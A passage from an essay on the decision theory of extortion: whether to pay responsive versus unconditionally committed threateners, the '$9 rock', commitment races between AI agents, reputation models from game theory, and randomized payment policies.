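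A designer only has to compare the results of different designs, so they can leave this question open. They can also change what an agent wants, for example by giving a CDT agent Schwarz's vengeful streak, or build in exceptions for recognizable faults. The table applies this approach to the blackmail with power surges at two fault rates, each the same for payers and refusers.

| Fault rate | Can the agent recognize faults? | Best policy to build in | Average loss |
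|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | Refuse every letter | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Pay only for faults | $0.10 |
| 1 in 500 | No | Pay every letter | $1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | Yes | Pay only for faults | $2 |

At the lower rate, a reliable way to recognize faults is worth $99.90 to each agent. At the higher rate, it is worth $998, because without it the agent does better to pay everyone. Both values assume that the blackmailer can't imitate a fault. If she can, an agent that pays whenever it sees an apparent fault will lose $1,000 to her, ten times what it would have lost at the lower rate by refusing every letter.

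## Adversaries who make themselves unresponsive in order to be paid

A blackmailer who fakes a fault exploits her target's exception for threats it couldn't have deterred. A target makes a much larger exception of this kind if it refuses adversaries who respond to its policy but pays those who have committed to threaten regardless of it. Imitators can then make the same commitment in order to be paid.

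If the target can tell apart the 75 responsive threateners, 15 unconditional committers and 10 payment-proof attackers in the earlier group, it can pay each committer $100,000 and refuse everyone else. It then suffers $500,000 in harm from each of the 10 payment-proof attackers and loses $6.5 million in total, compared with $12.5 million if it refused everyone. But if all 75 responsive threateners then become unconditional committers, the target has 90 committers to pay and loses $14 million. If more than 60 of the 75 do so, the target would have lost less by refusing everyone from the start.

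### The $9 rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an essay about logical decision theory (LDT), illustrates this temptation with a game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount it named. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

An agent playing against the rock gets $1 if it names $1 and nothing if it names more, so naming $1 and leaving the rock with $9 seems sensible. Two LDT agents playing each other can't average more than $5 each, because the game is symmetric. The rock therefore does better against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

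An agent that sees that the essay's LDT agent yields to a $9 rock might decide to name $9 every time. But the LDT agent yields only to a natural rock. If an agent has made itself as unresponsive as a rock, or somebody has programmed a robot to say $9, the LDT agent names more than $1 and both players get nothing.

Players who aren't so picky would attract imitators. Suppose ordinary players split the money evenly with one another and name $1 against anyone who always names $9. The first imitator gets $9 a game while everyone else gets about $5. Imitators get nothing when they play each other, so their advantage shrinks as they multiply. But it disappears only when they make up 80% of the players, and by then everyone averages $1.80 a game.

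The essay also uses the rock to prove that no agent does best in every game. An agent that always names $1 against the rock will average at most $5 against a copy of itself, while the rock would get $9 against that agent. An agent that sometimes names more will average less than $1 against the rock, while a second rock marked "$1" would get $1. A commenter thought the first comparison unfair, since an agent that yields to rocks but not to imitators is reacting to what its opponent is and not only to what it does. That may be a good defense of LDT, but neither it nor the proof helps a target decide what to do about rocks, because that depends on how many rocks are natural.

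Another commenter objected that a rock has no use for $9. If somebody painted the number on the rock and put it in front of the agent, that person is the agent's real opponent.

### Natural and manufactured boulders

The LessWrong commenter who pointed out that any driver swerves for a boulder also worried that if people swerve for things that can't reason about them, agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modeling other people in any detail. The post's author replied that one should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that exist because somebody expected people to swerve. Swerving for a landslide doesn't cause more landslides, but paying robbers whenever they block the road with a boulder gives them a reason to do it again.

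An older Arbital article, *Ultimatum game*, applies the same test to a robot that rejects any offer below $9 out of $10. If somebody designed the robot, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the designer averages slightly less than the $5 from an even split. If a robot that behaves identically is a natural feature of the environment, the proposer should give it the $9, just as a farmer should accept a poor crop.

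The test also covers intermediaries. A company may assign staff who have no authority to offer refunds to deal with angry customers. Arguing with the staff can't get a customer a refund, but the company chose to put them there, and it might choose differently if customers stopped giving up.

To use the test, a target has to know an adversary's history as well as its behavior. Reading the adversary's source code would reveal what it will do if refused, but not necessarily why anyone wrote it that way. Human cases can be just as hard. A man with a violent temper probably didn't acquire it in order to collect money, but a gang leader may have hired him because of it. If so, a shopkeeper who knows only the collector will wrongly conclude that nobody set up the threat in order to be paid.

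Evolved behavior is harder still to classify. Suppose an animal attacks any rival that won't give up its food, and its ancestors evolved this behavior because rivals usually gave way. Nobody designed the animal, so its unresponsiveness seems natural. Yet if rivals had all refused for enough generations, the behavior might have died out. The animal will still attack a single rival that refuses today.

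When a target can't tell imitators from natural committers, it has to use the threshold from the earlier calculation. Imitators count as responsive threateners there, because they wouldn't have committed themselves if they had expected a refusal. Only natural committers count as unconditional. They make up 15% of the group of 100, which is below the 20% threshold, so the target should refuse everyone. If it could recognize those 15, it would save $6 million.

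A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about superintelligent AI, draws a similar conclusion about hidden origins. If most rocks were once greedy decision makers who hid their past, people will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the disguise will stop working. The commenter regards the refusal as aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock remains. This seems right as an account of deterrence, but it has the drawback that targets also refuse rocks that were never decision makers.

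### When the maker expected people in general to yield

An imitator may not have thought about the particular target it ends up threatening. According to the LessWrong post, an imitator that became a boulder because it expected some possible agents to swerve is still making a threat, and the target should refuse.

Suppose a gang leader is deciding whether to irrevocably commit his gang to burning every shop whose owner won't pay. He would gain $1,000 from each owner who paid and lose $4,000 on each fire, so the plan is profitable if more than 80% of owners pay. He expects 900 of the 1,000 owners to pay, because shopkeepers usually do. If one of the 900 had been a known refuser, he would have expected 899 payments and gone ahead anyway. He would have held back only if at least 100 of them had been known refusers.

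The gang made itself unresponsive in order to be paid, so by the test of origin every owner should refuse. But an owner who refuses loses his shop and deters nobody unless at least 99 other owners decide as he does.

In another discussion, someone asked about almost the same case, in which a threatener commits itself because nearly everyone it expects to meet gives in, and accepts an occasional disaster with someone who won't. The reply was that one should estimate how much the threatener's decision depends on one's own and act accordingly. This is closer to what FDT recommends, and it would lead most of the owners to pay. The test of origin is therefore better for the owners as a group than for any individual owner.

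### The symmetry objection

Even a target that knows it is facing an imitator may not be able to rely on refusal. Critics of the deterrence argument object that a threatener can use the same reasoning as the target. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a conflict over a demand, each party does better if the other adapts to it than if it adapts to the other.
2. A party whose choice depends on what the other does can be steered by the other. To make the other side adapt, its own choice has to be independent.
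3. A target therefore has a reason to refuse whatever the threatener has committed itself to.
4. A threatener is in the same position, so it has a reason to commit itself whatever the target's policy is.
5. If both act on these reasons, the threatener carries out the harm and both of them lose.

The four combinations look like this:

| | Threatener adapts to the target | Threatener commits regardless |
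|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses regardless** | No threat | Harm |
| **Target adapts to the threatener** | Depends on who commits first | Target pays |

People who argue for refusing usually compare the two cells in the left-hand column, while an imitator compares the two in the bottom row. Each assumes that the other party will be the one to adapt.

DiGiovanni rejects that assumption because a target that won't adapt to the threatener has little reason to expect the threatener to adapt to it. Fair demands could still prevail if nearly everyone settled on them independently, but he also finds it implausible that they would.

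Being updateless doesn't remove the difficulty, since two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are still in a game of chicken, where each drives straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Suppose a threatener demands $100,000 and threatens $500,000 of harm. If the target thinks that only 10% of threateners would commit themselves against a known refuser, it should refuse, because refusing loses it $50,000 on average. The threatener thinks that 60% of targets would pay a committed threatener and that none would pay an uncommitted one. If carrying out the threat costs $50,000, committing brings in $40,000 on average, so it should commit. Both reason correctly from their own beliefs, but the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

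A policy could adapt to some facts and not to others, which Premise 2 might seem to overlook. Yudkowsky objected in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. The essay's author agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which facts later actions may depend on. Allowing more facts helps the agent respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it. No rule settles this choice for every set of beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may adopt conflicting policies.

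Another commenter on the essay concluded that neither choice in the game of chicken could be right against an opponent who always drives straight. Yielding gives others a reason to become such opponents, but refusing to yield makes the player one too, and two such players crash. The conclusion is too strong, because either choice can be right given what a player believes about its opponents. But the player can't get those beliefs from an argument about incentives alone.

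### Destroying refusers to keep other victims compliant

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) discusses an adversary who has a reason to harm known refusers. It starts from Yudkowsky's argument about a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "nuke", which reduces each player's payoff by 100. The players can read each other's code, so one can threaten to nuke the other unless it cooperates, and then defect against it. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would bother to threaten a rock this way, so an agent that can be threatened is doing worse than a rock and should behave like one.

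The questioner imagines an adversary who also nukes rocks, so that its other victims will believe that turning into a rock won't save them. The adversary reasons that "nuking the occasional rock is a price I'm willing to pay." What should a target do about this adversary?

Somebody answered with a calculation in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 5, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 while the defector gets 15. A target that gives in to extortionists always gets 2, because everyone then has a reason to extort it. If it nukes extortionists instead, it gets 10 from everyone it deters and −100 from anyone who extorts it anyway. Refusing to give in is better as long as less than about 7.3% of players would extort it regardless. This is the same threshold as before, since compared with mutual cooperation the target loses 8 by giving in and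 110 by being nuked, and 8/110 is about 7.3%.

The person who made the calculation thought natural extortionists were unlikely to be that common. But an adversary can also choose to destroy refusers. A lone refuser has to count such an adversary among the 7.3%, so the target also needs to know whether adversaries gain by destroying refusers.

With the same payoffs, the adversary loses 105 by nuking a refuser instead of settling for mutual defection, and gains 5 from each victim who gives in instead of cooperating on equal terms. To gain overall, it therefore needs each refuser's destruction to persuade more than 21 other victims to give in. That could easily happen if news spreads fast and most victims are undecided, but it is unlikely if few victims hear about it or if they would have given in anyway.

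Another participant thought an extortionist would do better to extort only the agents who give in and to cooperate with any others who will cooperate in return. These more prudent extortionists wouldn't destroy one another or waste anything on rocks. But victims who notice that rocks are safe have a strong reason to become rocks themselves, which the questioner's adversary was trying to prevent.

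Like the gang with a thousand shops, this adversary ignores a single target's refusal, but its behavior depends on what the other targets do. If every target refused, it would have no one to influence by making itself unresponsive.

### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever refuses to adapt, threateners and targets both want to commit before the other side does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what could follow among agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice produced their present options. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two of them meet, the one that committed first can largely control what the other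 does.

An agent counts as committing first if it commits before it has learned or worked out what the other is committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. Thinking alone can reveal an opponent's commitments, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much. Clever agents may therefore make foolish commitments. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine that she could have bound herself to any threat she liked.

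Agents who only want to protect themselves can also end up in a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If they are dividing $100 and the second party can't use more than $50, the Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each party has committed to the solution that favors it, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

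One objection is that a commitment is useless if the other side can't see it. If a driver in a game of chicken puts on a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. This works if everyone knows about the blindfold. But wearing one is itself a commitment to act on one's prior beliefs, and two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will crash.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that agents should commit before reading each other's commitments but denies that they need to hurry. It mainly considers trade between distant civilizations that can't communicate and have to simulate each other instead. Each civilization must commit before it simulates the others, and before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is close, so it has time to think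 carefully. The essay dismisses the very simple agents that win in thought experiments. It argues that a real agent as simple as a rock would either be powerless or have been made by something more intelligent, which would then be the real opponent.

Careful agents might still demand slightly too much, and the essay proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys any part of the other's share above 49%, plus a further half a percentage point of the pie from that share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is lost.

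Larger disagreements destroy much more of the pie. If both sides demanded 60% and followed the same rule, each would be left with 20%, and if both demanded two-thirds, they would destroy the whole pie. The rule would split the $100 in the bargaining example into $33.33 for the first party and $16.67 for the second, with the rest destroyed. That is better than all-out war, but either party would have done better to accept the other's solution. The essay predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands closely enough to avoid this. That may be right, but the two parties in the example disagree about a definition, which more time to think might not settle.

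The essay's author soon lost confidence in the main argument. In an update on 13 April 2025, the author admitted that an agent might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A target that refuses rocks could make an exception for any adversary that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. This looks harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged those adversaries to become rocks. But if targets reason this way, an adversary benefits from becoming a rock after all, as long as it doesn't know about the benefit.

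Nobody could deliberately exploit that exception, because that would require knowing about it. But a process that copied successful agents without understanding their success could still fill the world with unresponsive agents. A tentative answer is that a target's refusal might discourage even agents too simple to simulate the target, because the target's reasoning may be built from simpler steps that those agents can imagine.

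### What might favor one side

People who raise the symmetry objection generally allow that something could break the tie. One candidate is that refusing is easier than threatening. A refuser only has to do nothing, like Yudkowsky's rock, while a committed threatener has to carry out its threat, at a loss to itself, every time it meets a refuser. This difference helps targets when the threatener would lose a lot. It doesn't help much against an arsonist, who needs only a box of matches, and Schelling's small game shows that a committed threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target.

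Targets may also be able to cooperate, since each benefits when the others refuse. But threateners benefit from each other's firmness too. When one gang burns the shop of an owner who refused to pay, owners in the next town become more willing to pay a different gang.

Moderate demands have an advantage because they are compatible with each other. Two players who both demand $5 get $5 each, while two who both demand $9 get nothing. DiGiovanni accepts this and adds that evolution tends to favor a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. He doubts that the argument applies to every possible mind, since an agent with unusual values might lose so little in a conflict that a high demand seemed worth the risk.

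A participant in the discussion of commitment races put more weight on history, arguing that few agents begin as pure calculators of consequences. People get angry when someone bullies them, and cultures teach them to resist, so bullies waste resources on fights and may find everyone else allied against them. Another participant replied that people are rather bad at resisting. Many give in to empty threats, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people might pick up these habits too.

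Yudkowsky is the most optimistic. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way of dealing with each other that gives neither an incentive to outmaneuver the other, though *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived such a solution from first principles. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* questions whether intelligence helps with this problem, because smarter bargainers are better at tricking each other as well as at coordinating. Similarly, a stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. DiGiovanni adds that intelligent agents may bargain differently if they learned from different opponents.

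Competition could eliminate reckless threateners over time. An agent that commits to aggression bets heavily on its early beliefs about others, and *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares it to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings and eventually goes broke. The essay notes that agents who always adapt might also lose their resources as others exploit them, and it doesn't predict which effect would be stronger. Selection against reckless commitments wouldn't necessarily favor refusers either, because a target that refuses no matter what is making the same sort of bet and can lose everything to the first threatener that has also stopped adapting.

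## Telling a responsive adversary from an unresponsive one

Receiving a threat gives the target evidence about who sent it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the target's reputation. Suppose 90% of a company's possible adversaries are responsive threateners and 10% are unconditional committers. The responsive threateners are right 99% of the time about whether the company pays or refuses.

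### What the arrival of a threat reveals

Out of 1,000 such adversaries, 100 are committers and 900 are responsive. If the company is known to refuse, all 100 committers threaten it, and so do nine responsive adversaries who have misjudged it, so committers send 100 of the 109 threats, or 92%. If the company is known to pay, the 100 committers and 891 responsive adversaries threaten it, and committers send 10% of the threats.

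Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same results:

P(committer | threat) = P(committer) × P(threat | committer) / P(threat).

For a refuser who receives a threat, the probability that the adversary is unresponsive is 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.92. A responsive adversary threatens a payer with probability 0.99 instead of 0.01, so the payer's result is about 0.10, almost the same as before the threat arrived.

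The refuser's inference becomes less reliable as its adversaries misjudge more of their targets. If they misjudged one target in ten, a threat would have a 53% chance of coming from a committer, and if they misjudged one in five, the chance would be 36%.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) similarly points out that states choose which disputes to start according to how hard they expect the defender to resist. States that challenge a defender known for firmness tend to want the prize enough to risk war, so the defender's warnings after the challenge are most likely to fail when they are most credible. Some researchers had looked at such crises and concluded that deterrent threats almost never work.

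A refuser could make the same mistake by looking only at the threats it receives. Refusing prevents 882 of the 991 threats a payer would have received, but the refuser sees only the remaining 109. Nearly all of those come from adversaries it couldn't have deterred, so refusing may seem pointless.

The refuser could also make the more tempting mistake of paying because a threat almost certainly came from a committer. Suppose each adversary demands $100,000 and threatens $500,000 of harm. Paying would then seem to save $400,000 and encourage nobody. But as with the power surge that left no sign, a good predictor will treat anyone who reasons this way as a payer. Responsive adversaries will then make threats too, and the chance that a threat came from a committer will fall back to 10%.

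Not every adversary is such a good predictor, so a company might try refusing in public and paying in secret. Its average loss per possible adversary would be $10,900 if nobody found out, compared with $54,500 if it really refused and $99,100 if it paid openly. Paying in secret costs less than refusing as long as fewer than about half of the responsive threateners detect it. The secret is hard to keep, though, because every payment reveals it to the adversary who collects the money.

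*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that an updateless agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. This policy would protect the company from this trap, but the company would also ignore evidence that no threatener could fake, like the error code in the blackmail example.

### Learning from an adversary's record

A target may know how an adversary has treated others. Game theorists have studied what such a record shows, starting with the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store. The store has a shop in each of 20 towns, and one rival in each town decides whether to open, one after another. If a rival opens, the store can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The store wants to frighten rivals away, so it is the threatener, and each rival is a target who capitulates by staying out.

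In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten, so it would share the market, and the rival opens because it knows this. A price war in the second-last town therefore wouldn't keep that rival out, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so a store that everyone knows cares only about profit can't frighten any of its rivals.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, change one assumption by allowing a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary, "weak" store then has a reason to fight early rivals, because sharing the market even once would prove that it was weak and bring in every later rival. If a rival gains as much from a peaceful opening as it loses in a price war, it will stay out with *n* towns left when the chance that the store is strong exceeds (1/2)ⁿ. A chance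 of one in 1,000 is enough to keep rivals out while at least ten towns remain.

While many towns remain, rivals learn nothing from a price war, because weak and strong stores would both fight. They learn something only near the end, when a weak store starts to give up. If the chance of a strong store is 10% and three towns are left, a weak store that faces a rival fights only a third of the time. A price war then raises the chance that the store is strong to 25%, and another in the next town raises it to 50%. Only a strong store would fight in the last town, so a price war there would prove the store is strong, but no rival would be left to use the information.

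In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), no store enjoys fighting, but price wars cost some stores more than others. There is also a small chance that the store is mechanical, meaning that it always fights. A store that isn't mechanical fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which gets lower as fewer towns remain. Rivals who see an unbroken record of price wars can infer only that the store is mechanical or that its cost is below the lowest cutoff so far. Once the store shares a market, rivals know it isn't mechanical, and it never fights again.

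Few rivals would test the store. Suppose each of them could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as from opening without a fight. If the chance that the store is mechanical is about one in 1,000, a store that always fights will face at most four rivals, however many towns it serves. With a chance of one in a million it will face at most nine, and with one in a billion at most 14. A reputation for fighting therefore limits the evidence anyone gathers about whether the store deserves it.

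Identifying a weak store may not help a rival either. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the first of two rivals to decide knows for certain that the store would rather share, and the store knows that the rival knows. The store would still fight, because it can't tell whether the second rival knows too, so the first rival stays out. Similarly, a shopkeeper who correctly sees that an extortionist hates burning shops could still lose his shop if the extortionist has other shopkeepers to impress.

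These models show how to revise an estimate of an adversary's type but not what the initial estimate should be. Milgrom and Roberts list several reasons why rivals might doubt that a store is calculating its profits town by town. The store might have committed itself in advance, be playing a larger game, or be run by managers who want different things. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by assuming the right small doubt, and they think game theory doesn't help in choosing which doubt to assume.

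### Waiting to see who gives in

If both sides can hold out, a target may learn more by waiting. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two people dividing a sum of money. Either may be obstinate, always demanding the same share and rejecting anything less. Ordinary bargainers copy the obstinate ones, hoping the other side will give in.

How much an opening demand reveals depends on how many people copy it. Let *z* be the share of bargainers who are obstinate, *π* the share of obstinate bargainers who make this particular demand, and *μ* the share of ordinary bargainers who copy it. After hearing the demand, the chance that the bargainer is obstinate is

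zπ / (zπ + (1 − z)μ).

Suppose 5% of bargainers are obstinate and a fifth of those demand 60% of the money. If half of the ordinary bargainers also demand 60%, someone who makes the demand has only a 2% chance of being obstinate, down from 5% before he made it. If only 2% of the ordinary bargainers make the same demand, the chance is 34%.

After the opening demands, each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose both demand 60% and each day's delay costs a bargainer 1% of whatever he eventually gets. If he gives in now, he gets 40% of the money, so waiting another day costs him 0.4% of the total. If the other side gives in first, he gets an extra 20% of the total. So he is willing to keep waiting only if the other side has at least about a 2% chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium ordinary bargainers give in at the rate that produces this chance.

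Since obstinate bargainers never give in, the longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely he is to be obstinate. The chance rises from 5% at the start to about 14% after 50 days and 37% after 100, and reaches 100% at about 150 days. But an ordinary bargainer who waits to find out expects no more than the 40% he could have had on the first day, and the two sides together lose more than a fifth of the money on average.

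People seem to copy stubborn bargainers. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in the laboratory and found that their subjects imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

The ordinary bargainers in this model only pretend to be obstinate. They can still give in, so a target can expose them by waiting. An imitator that has truly bound itself will hold out for as long as a natural committer would, so a target that waits will learn that the commitment is real but not why the adversary made it.

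### When more evidence doesn't help

Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* explains why even unlimited observation may leave this sort of question open. A model is unidentifiable if other models predict exactly the same observations. His example uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder can reject it.

A responder who keeps rejecting low offers may dislike unfairness or have committed himself to rejecting it, in which case he would turn down a low offer even if he never played again. Or he may be building a reputation so that people will offer him more in future. Clifton represents the dislike of unfairness by a number, *F*, and the expected benefit of a reputation by another, *I*. The responder regards any offer below 40% as unfair and accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds *F* + *I*.

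Clifton compares two responders, one who mostly dislikes unfairness (*F* = 0.15, *I* = 0.05) and one who mostly wants a reputation (*F* = 0.05, *I* = 0.15). Both reject offers below 20% and accept offers above that, so a proposer couldn't tell them apart however many games it watched them play.

The difference matters when the proposer meets the responder in a game they both know is the last. A reputation is worthless then, so only *F* counts. The responder who dislikes unfairness will accept anything above 15%, while the one who wanted a reputation will accept anything above 5%. A proposer who thinks the two equally likely does best to offer slightly more than 15%. But if he is 90% sure that the responder only wanted a reputation, he does slightly better on average by offering just over 5%. If he is wrong, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing. He can't discover his mistake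 beforehand from the million earlier games, because they fit both explanations equally well.

Responsive and unresponsive adversaries both threaten targets that pay, so a company that has paid 50 demands knows no more about whether its adversaries are responsive than it did after the first. They differ only in whether they threaten targets known to refuse. To learn from its own experience, the company would have to become known for refusing and risk the threatened harm, so it has good reason to study other targets that already refuse.

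Adversaries can also deliberately make themselves harder to identify, as weak stores do when they fight. Clifton suggests choosing one's initial beliefs carefully and keeping a wide range of explanations in mind instead of settling on one that happens to fit. Keeping a wide range in mind is hard because each side may also have to consider what the other believes about it.

### Signs that an adversary is responsive

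A threatener usually gains by seeming unresponsive, at least when targets give in to threateners they can't deter, and it has little reason to fake responsiveness. Evidence that an adversary would have backed off from a target that refuses is therefore more trustworthy than evidence that it wouldn't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threateners and targets both want to appear resolute whatever their real policies, so each should consider only how strong the other's signals are. An announcement is a very weak signal because it is so easy to make.

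The best evidence that adversaries are responsive is that known refusers receive fewer threats than similar payers. Suppose adversaries threaten 30% of payers each year, and would threaten 10% of refusers if they are responsive but 30% if they aren't. It would then be about ten times as likely for exactly two of 20 known refusers to receive threats in a year if the adversaries are responsive than if they aren't.

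Adversaries can distort this comparison by attacking a few refusers to seem indifferent to refusal, which is easy if carrying out the threat does them little harm. Some targets also distort it by claiming to refuse while secretly giving in. Adversaries who know this will keep threatening them, and so will look less responsive than they are.

Demands that vary with the target's wealth are weaker evidence that an adversary is responsive. They show that the adversary has looked at the target and expects to collect something, but a gang can set its price by a company's revenue without considering whether the company is likely to pay. If a gang asks for less from companies with a reputation for being difficult, that is stronger evidence, because the gang has clearly considered that they might refuse.

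A gang can hide this sign by demanding the same amount from everyone, sometimes at little cost. Suppose half of its targets can pay $100,000 and the other half only $10,000. If every target pays when it can, tailored demands bring in an average of $55,000 per target, and a flat demand of $100,000 brings in $50,000. With the flat demand, though, the gang has to carry out its threat against the half who can't pay.

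An adversary's research before making a threat can also help show whether it is responsive. An adversary who read a company's accounts may only have wanted to know how much to ask for, but one who looked for its past payments, or asked its staff who would approve one, probably wanted to know whether it would give in. This research is easy to hide, so finding no trace of it is weak evidence that the adversary did none.

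The execution cost limits how unresponsive an adversary can afford to be. If it gains *c* from each target that pays and loses *k* on each that refuses, threatening everyone blindly is profitable only if the share of payers exceeds

k / (c + k).

In the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target gives in and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so making threats without checking how targets would respond is profitable only if at least 99.9% of them give in. Someone who makes such a threat has probably checked first, unless she wants the harm for its own sake or hasn't thought about the cost. If a threat instead costs $10 to carry out and could bring in $1,000, making threats without checking is profitable once about 1% of targets give in, so a target should be much less confident that anyone checked.

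Adversaries can also misrepresent how bad carrying out the threat would be for them. An extortionist may claim to love fires, or burn a shed to show that he doesn't mind burning the shop. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions carrying out part of a threat to show commitment. A small fire is better evidence than a boast, but an extortionist who dreads the consequences of a large fire might still set a small one. Facts he can't easily change, such as the prison sentence he would face, are a better guide.

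None of these signs reliably separates imitators from natural committers, because an imitator may have done all its research before it bound itself.

### Reading an adversary's source code

If the adversary is a computer program and the target can read its code, the target can test it by running it twice, once with a copy of the target that pays and once with a copy that refuses. The program is responsive if it threatens only the payer. This test is better than checking whether the code runs a model of the target before making a threat, because the program might run the model without using the result.

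Reading the adversary's code is the most direct test, but it can miss responsiveness that lies outside the code. For example, the code of the program in the Mechanical Blackmail would not reveal its owner's prediction. A program might also contain a table of which industries usually pay, and so respond to the target's industry but not to the target. And an adversary could show the target one program while running another.

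DiGiovanni describes a related difficulty with promises between AI systems. One system might agree to a procedure that makes conflict less damaging, but only if the other promises not to demand more because of it. To check that promise, the first system would have to know what the other would have demanded without the procedure, even though many other things also influenced the other's decision. DiGiovanni thinks this promise may be harder to verify than other commitments. Responsiveness is just as hard to verify in a system that learns and changes, because it depends on what the system would have done if it had expected a refusal.

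The test may also never finish if the target runs the threatener's program to decide whether to pay, and that program runs the target's to decide whether to threaten. Programs can avoid this loop in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni mentions programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and more flexible ones that look for a proof that the other will cooperate. These methods don't require FDT, because each program reads the other's code. But they work because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas a threatener and a target each want the other to give way.

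As the symmetry objection implies, even perfect knowledge of each other's code wouldn't settle which of them does.

### Two kinds of mistake

A target that relies on such signs will sometimes mistake a committer for a responsive threatener and refuse, and sometimes make the opposite mistake and pay. If the payment is $100,000 and the harm is $500,000, wrongly refusing costs $400,000 more than paying, while wrongly paying costs $100,000, so one wrong refusal costs as much as four wrong payments.

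But responsive threateners may be much more common. Suppose 90 of 100 adversaries are responsive and 10 are committers, and the target misclassifies a tenth of each. It wrongly refuses one committer, which costs an extra $400,000, and wrongly pays nine responsive threateners, which costs $900,000. Each wrong payment costs less than the wrong refusal, but wrong payments cost more in total because there are nine times as many responsive threateners.

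Fakery makes wrong payments more common still. Suppose the target pays only adversaries that show some sign of being unconditional, and nine of the 10 committers show it. Leaving aside accidental misjudgments, the target pays those nine and suffers the harm from the tenth, for a total of $1.4 million. Refusing everyone would cost $5 million. Each responsive threatener that learns to fake the sign adds $100,000, so relying on the sign is worthwhile only if fewer than 36 of the 90 can do so. In general, if a share *s* of *b* committers show the sign and a share *f* of *a* responsive threateners fake it, the target should use it only if

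f / s < b(h − c) / (ac).

As in the earlier threshold, *a* and *b* count the adversaries who would threaten a payer. A known refuser therefore shouldn't use the first example's 92% here, because it would make almost any sign look good enough.

Experience is a poor guide to weighing the two mistakes. A manager who wrongly refuses sees how much harm follows. But when a manager wrongly pays, the adversary keeps its word and leaves, so paying looks like a success, and the manager never learns that a reputation for refusing would have deterred the adversary from making the threat.

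## Policies between always paying and always refusing

A target that can't tell its adversaries apart has to treat them all alike, but it doesn't have to always pay or always refuse. It can pay at random, rarely enough that a threatener should expect to lose by threatening it. It can also try to reduce the harm it suffers when a threatener carries out a threat.

### Paying just rarely enough

The idea began as a way of handling honest disagreements about fairness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two players get 12 points each if they cooperate and 8 each if they can't agree. Suppose the first player thinks it deserves 13, leaving 11 for the second. The second player should refuse that split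 but could accept one that gives the first player 11 and itself 10. The first player then gets 11 instead of 12, so it gains nothing from its unusual idea of fairness.

*Ultimatum game* describes a later version in which the responder accepts unfair offers with some probability. A responder who thinks an even split of $10 is fair accepts a $4 offer 83% of the time. The proposer then averages $4.98 (83% of $6), slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. The responder averages $3.32, whereas a responder who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing.

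The LessWrong post that distinguished natural boulders from manufactured ones extends this rule to threats. Suppose a threatener gains *d* if the target pays and loses *e* if it has to carry out the threat, both compared with leaving the target alone. If the target pays with probability *q*, a threat brings the threatener an average of

qd − (1 − q)e.

This is negative, and the threat isn't worth making, if

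q < e / (d + e).

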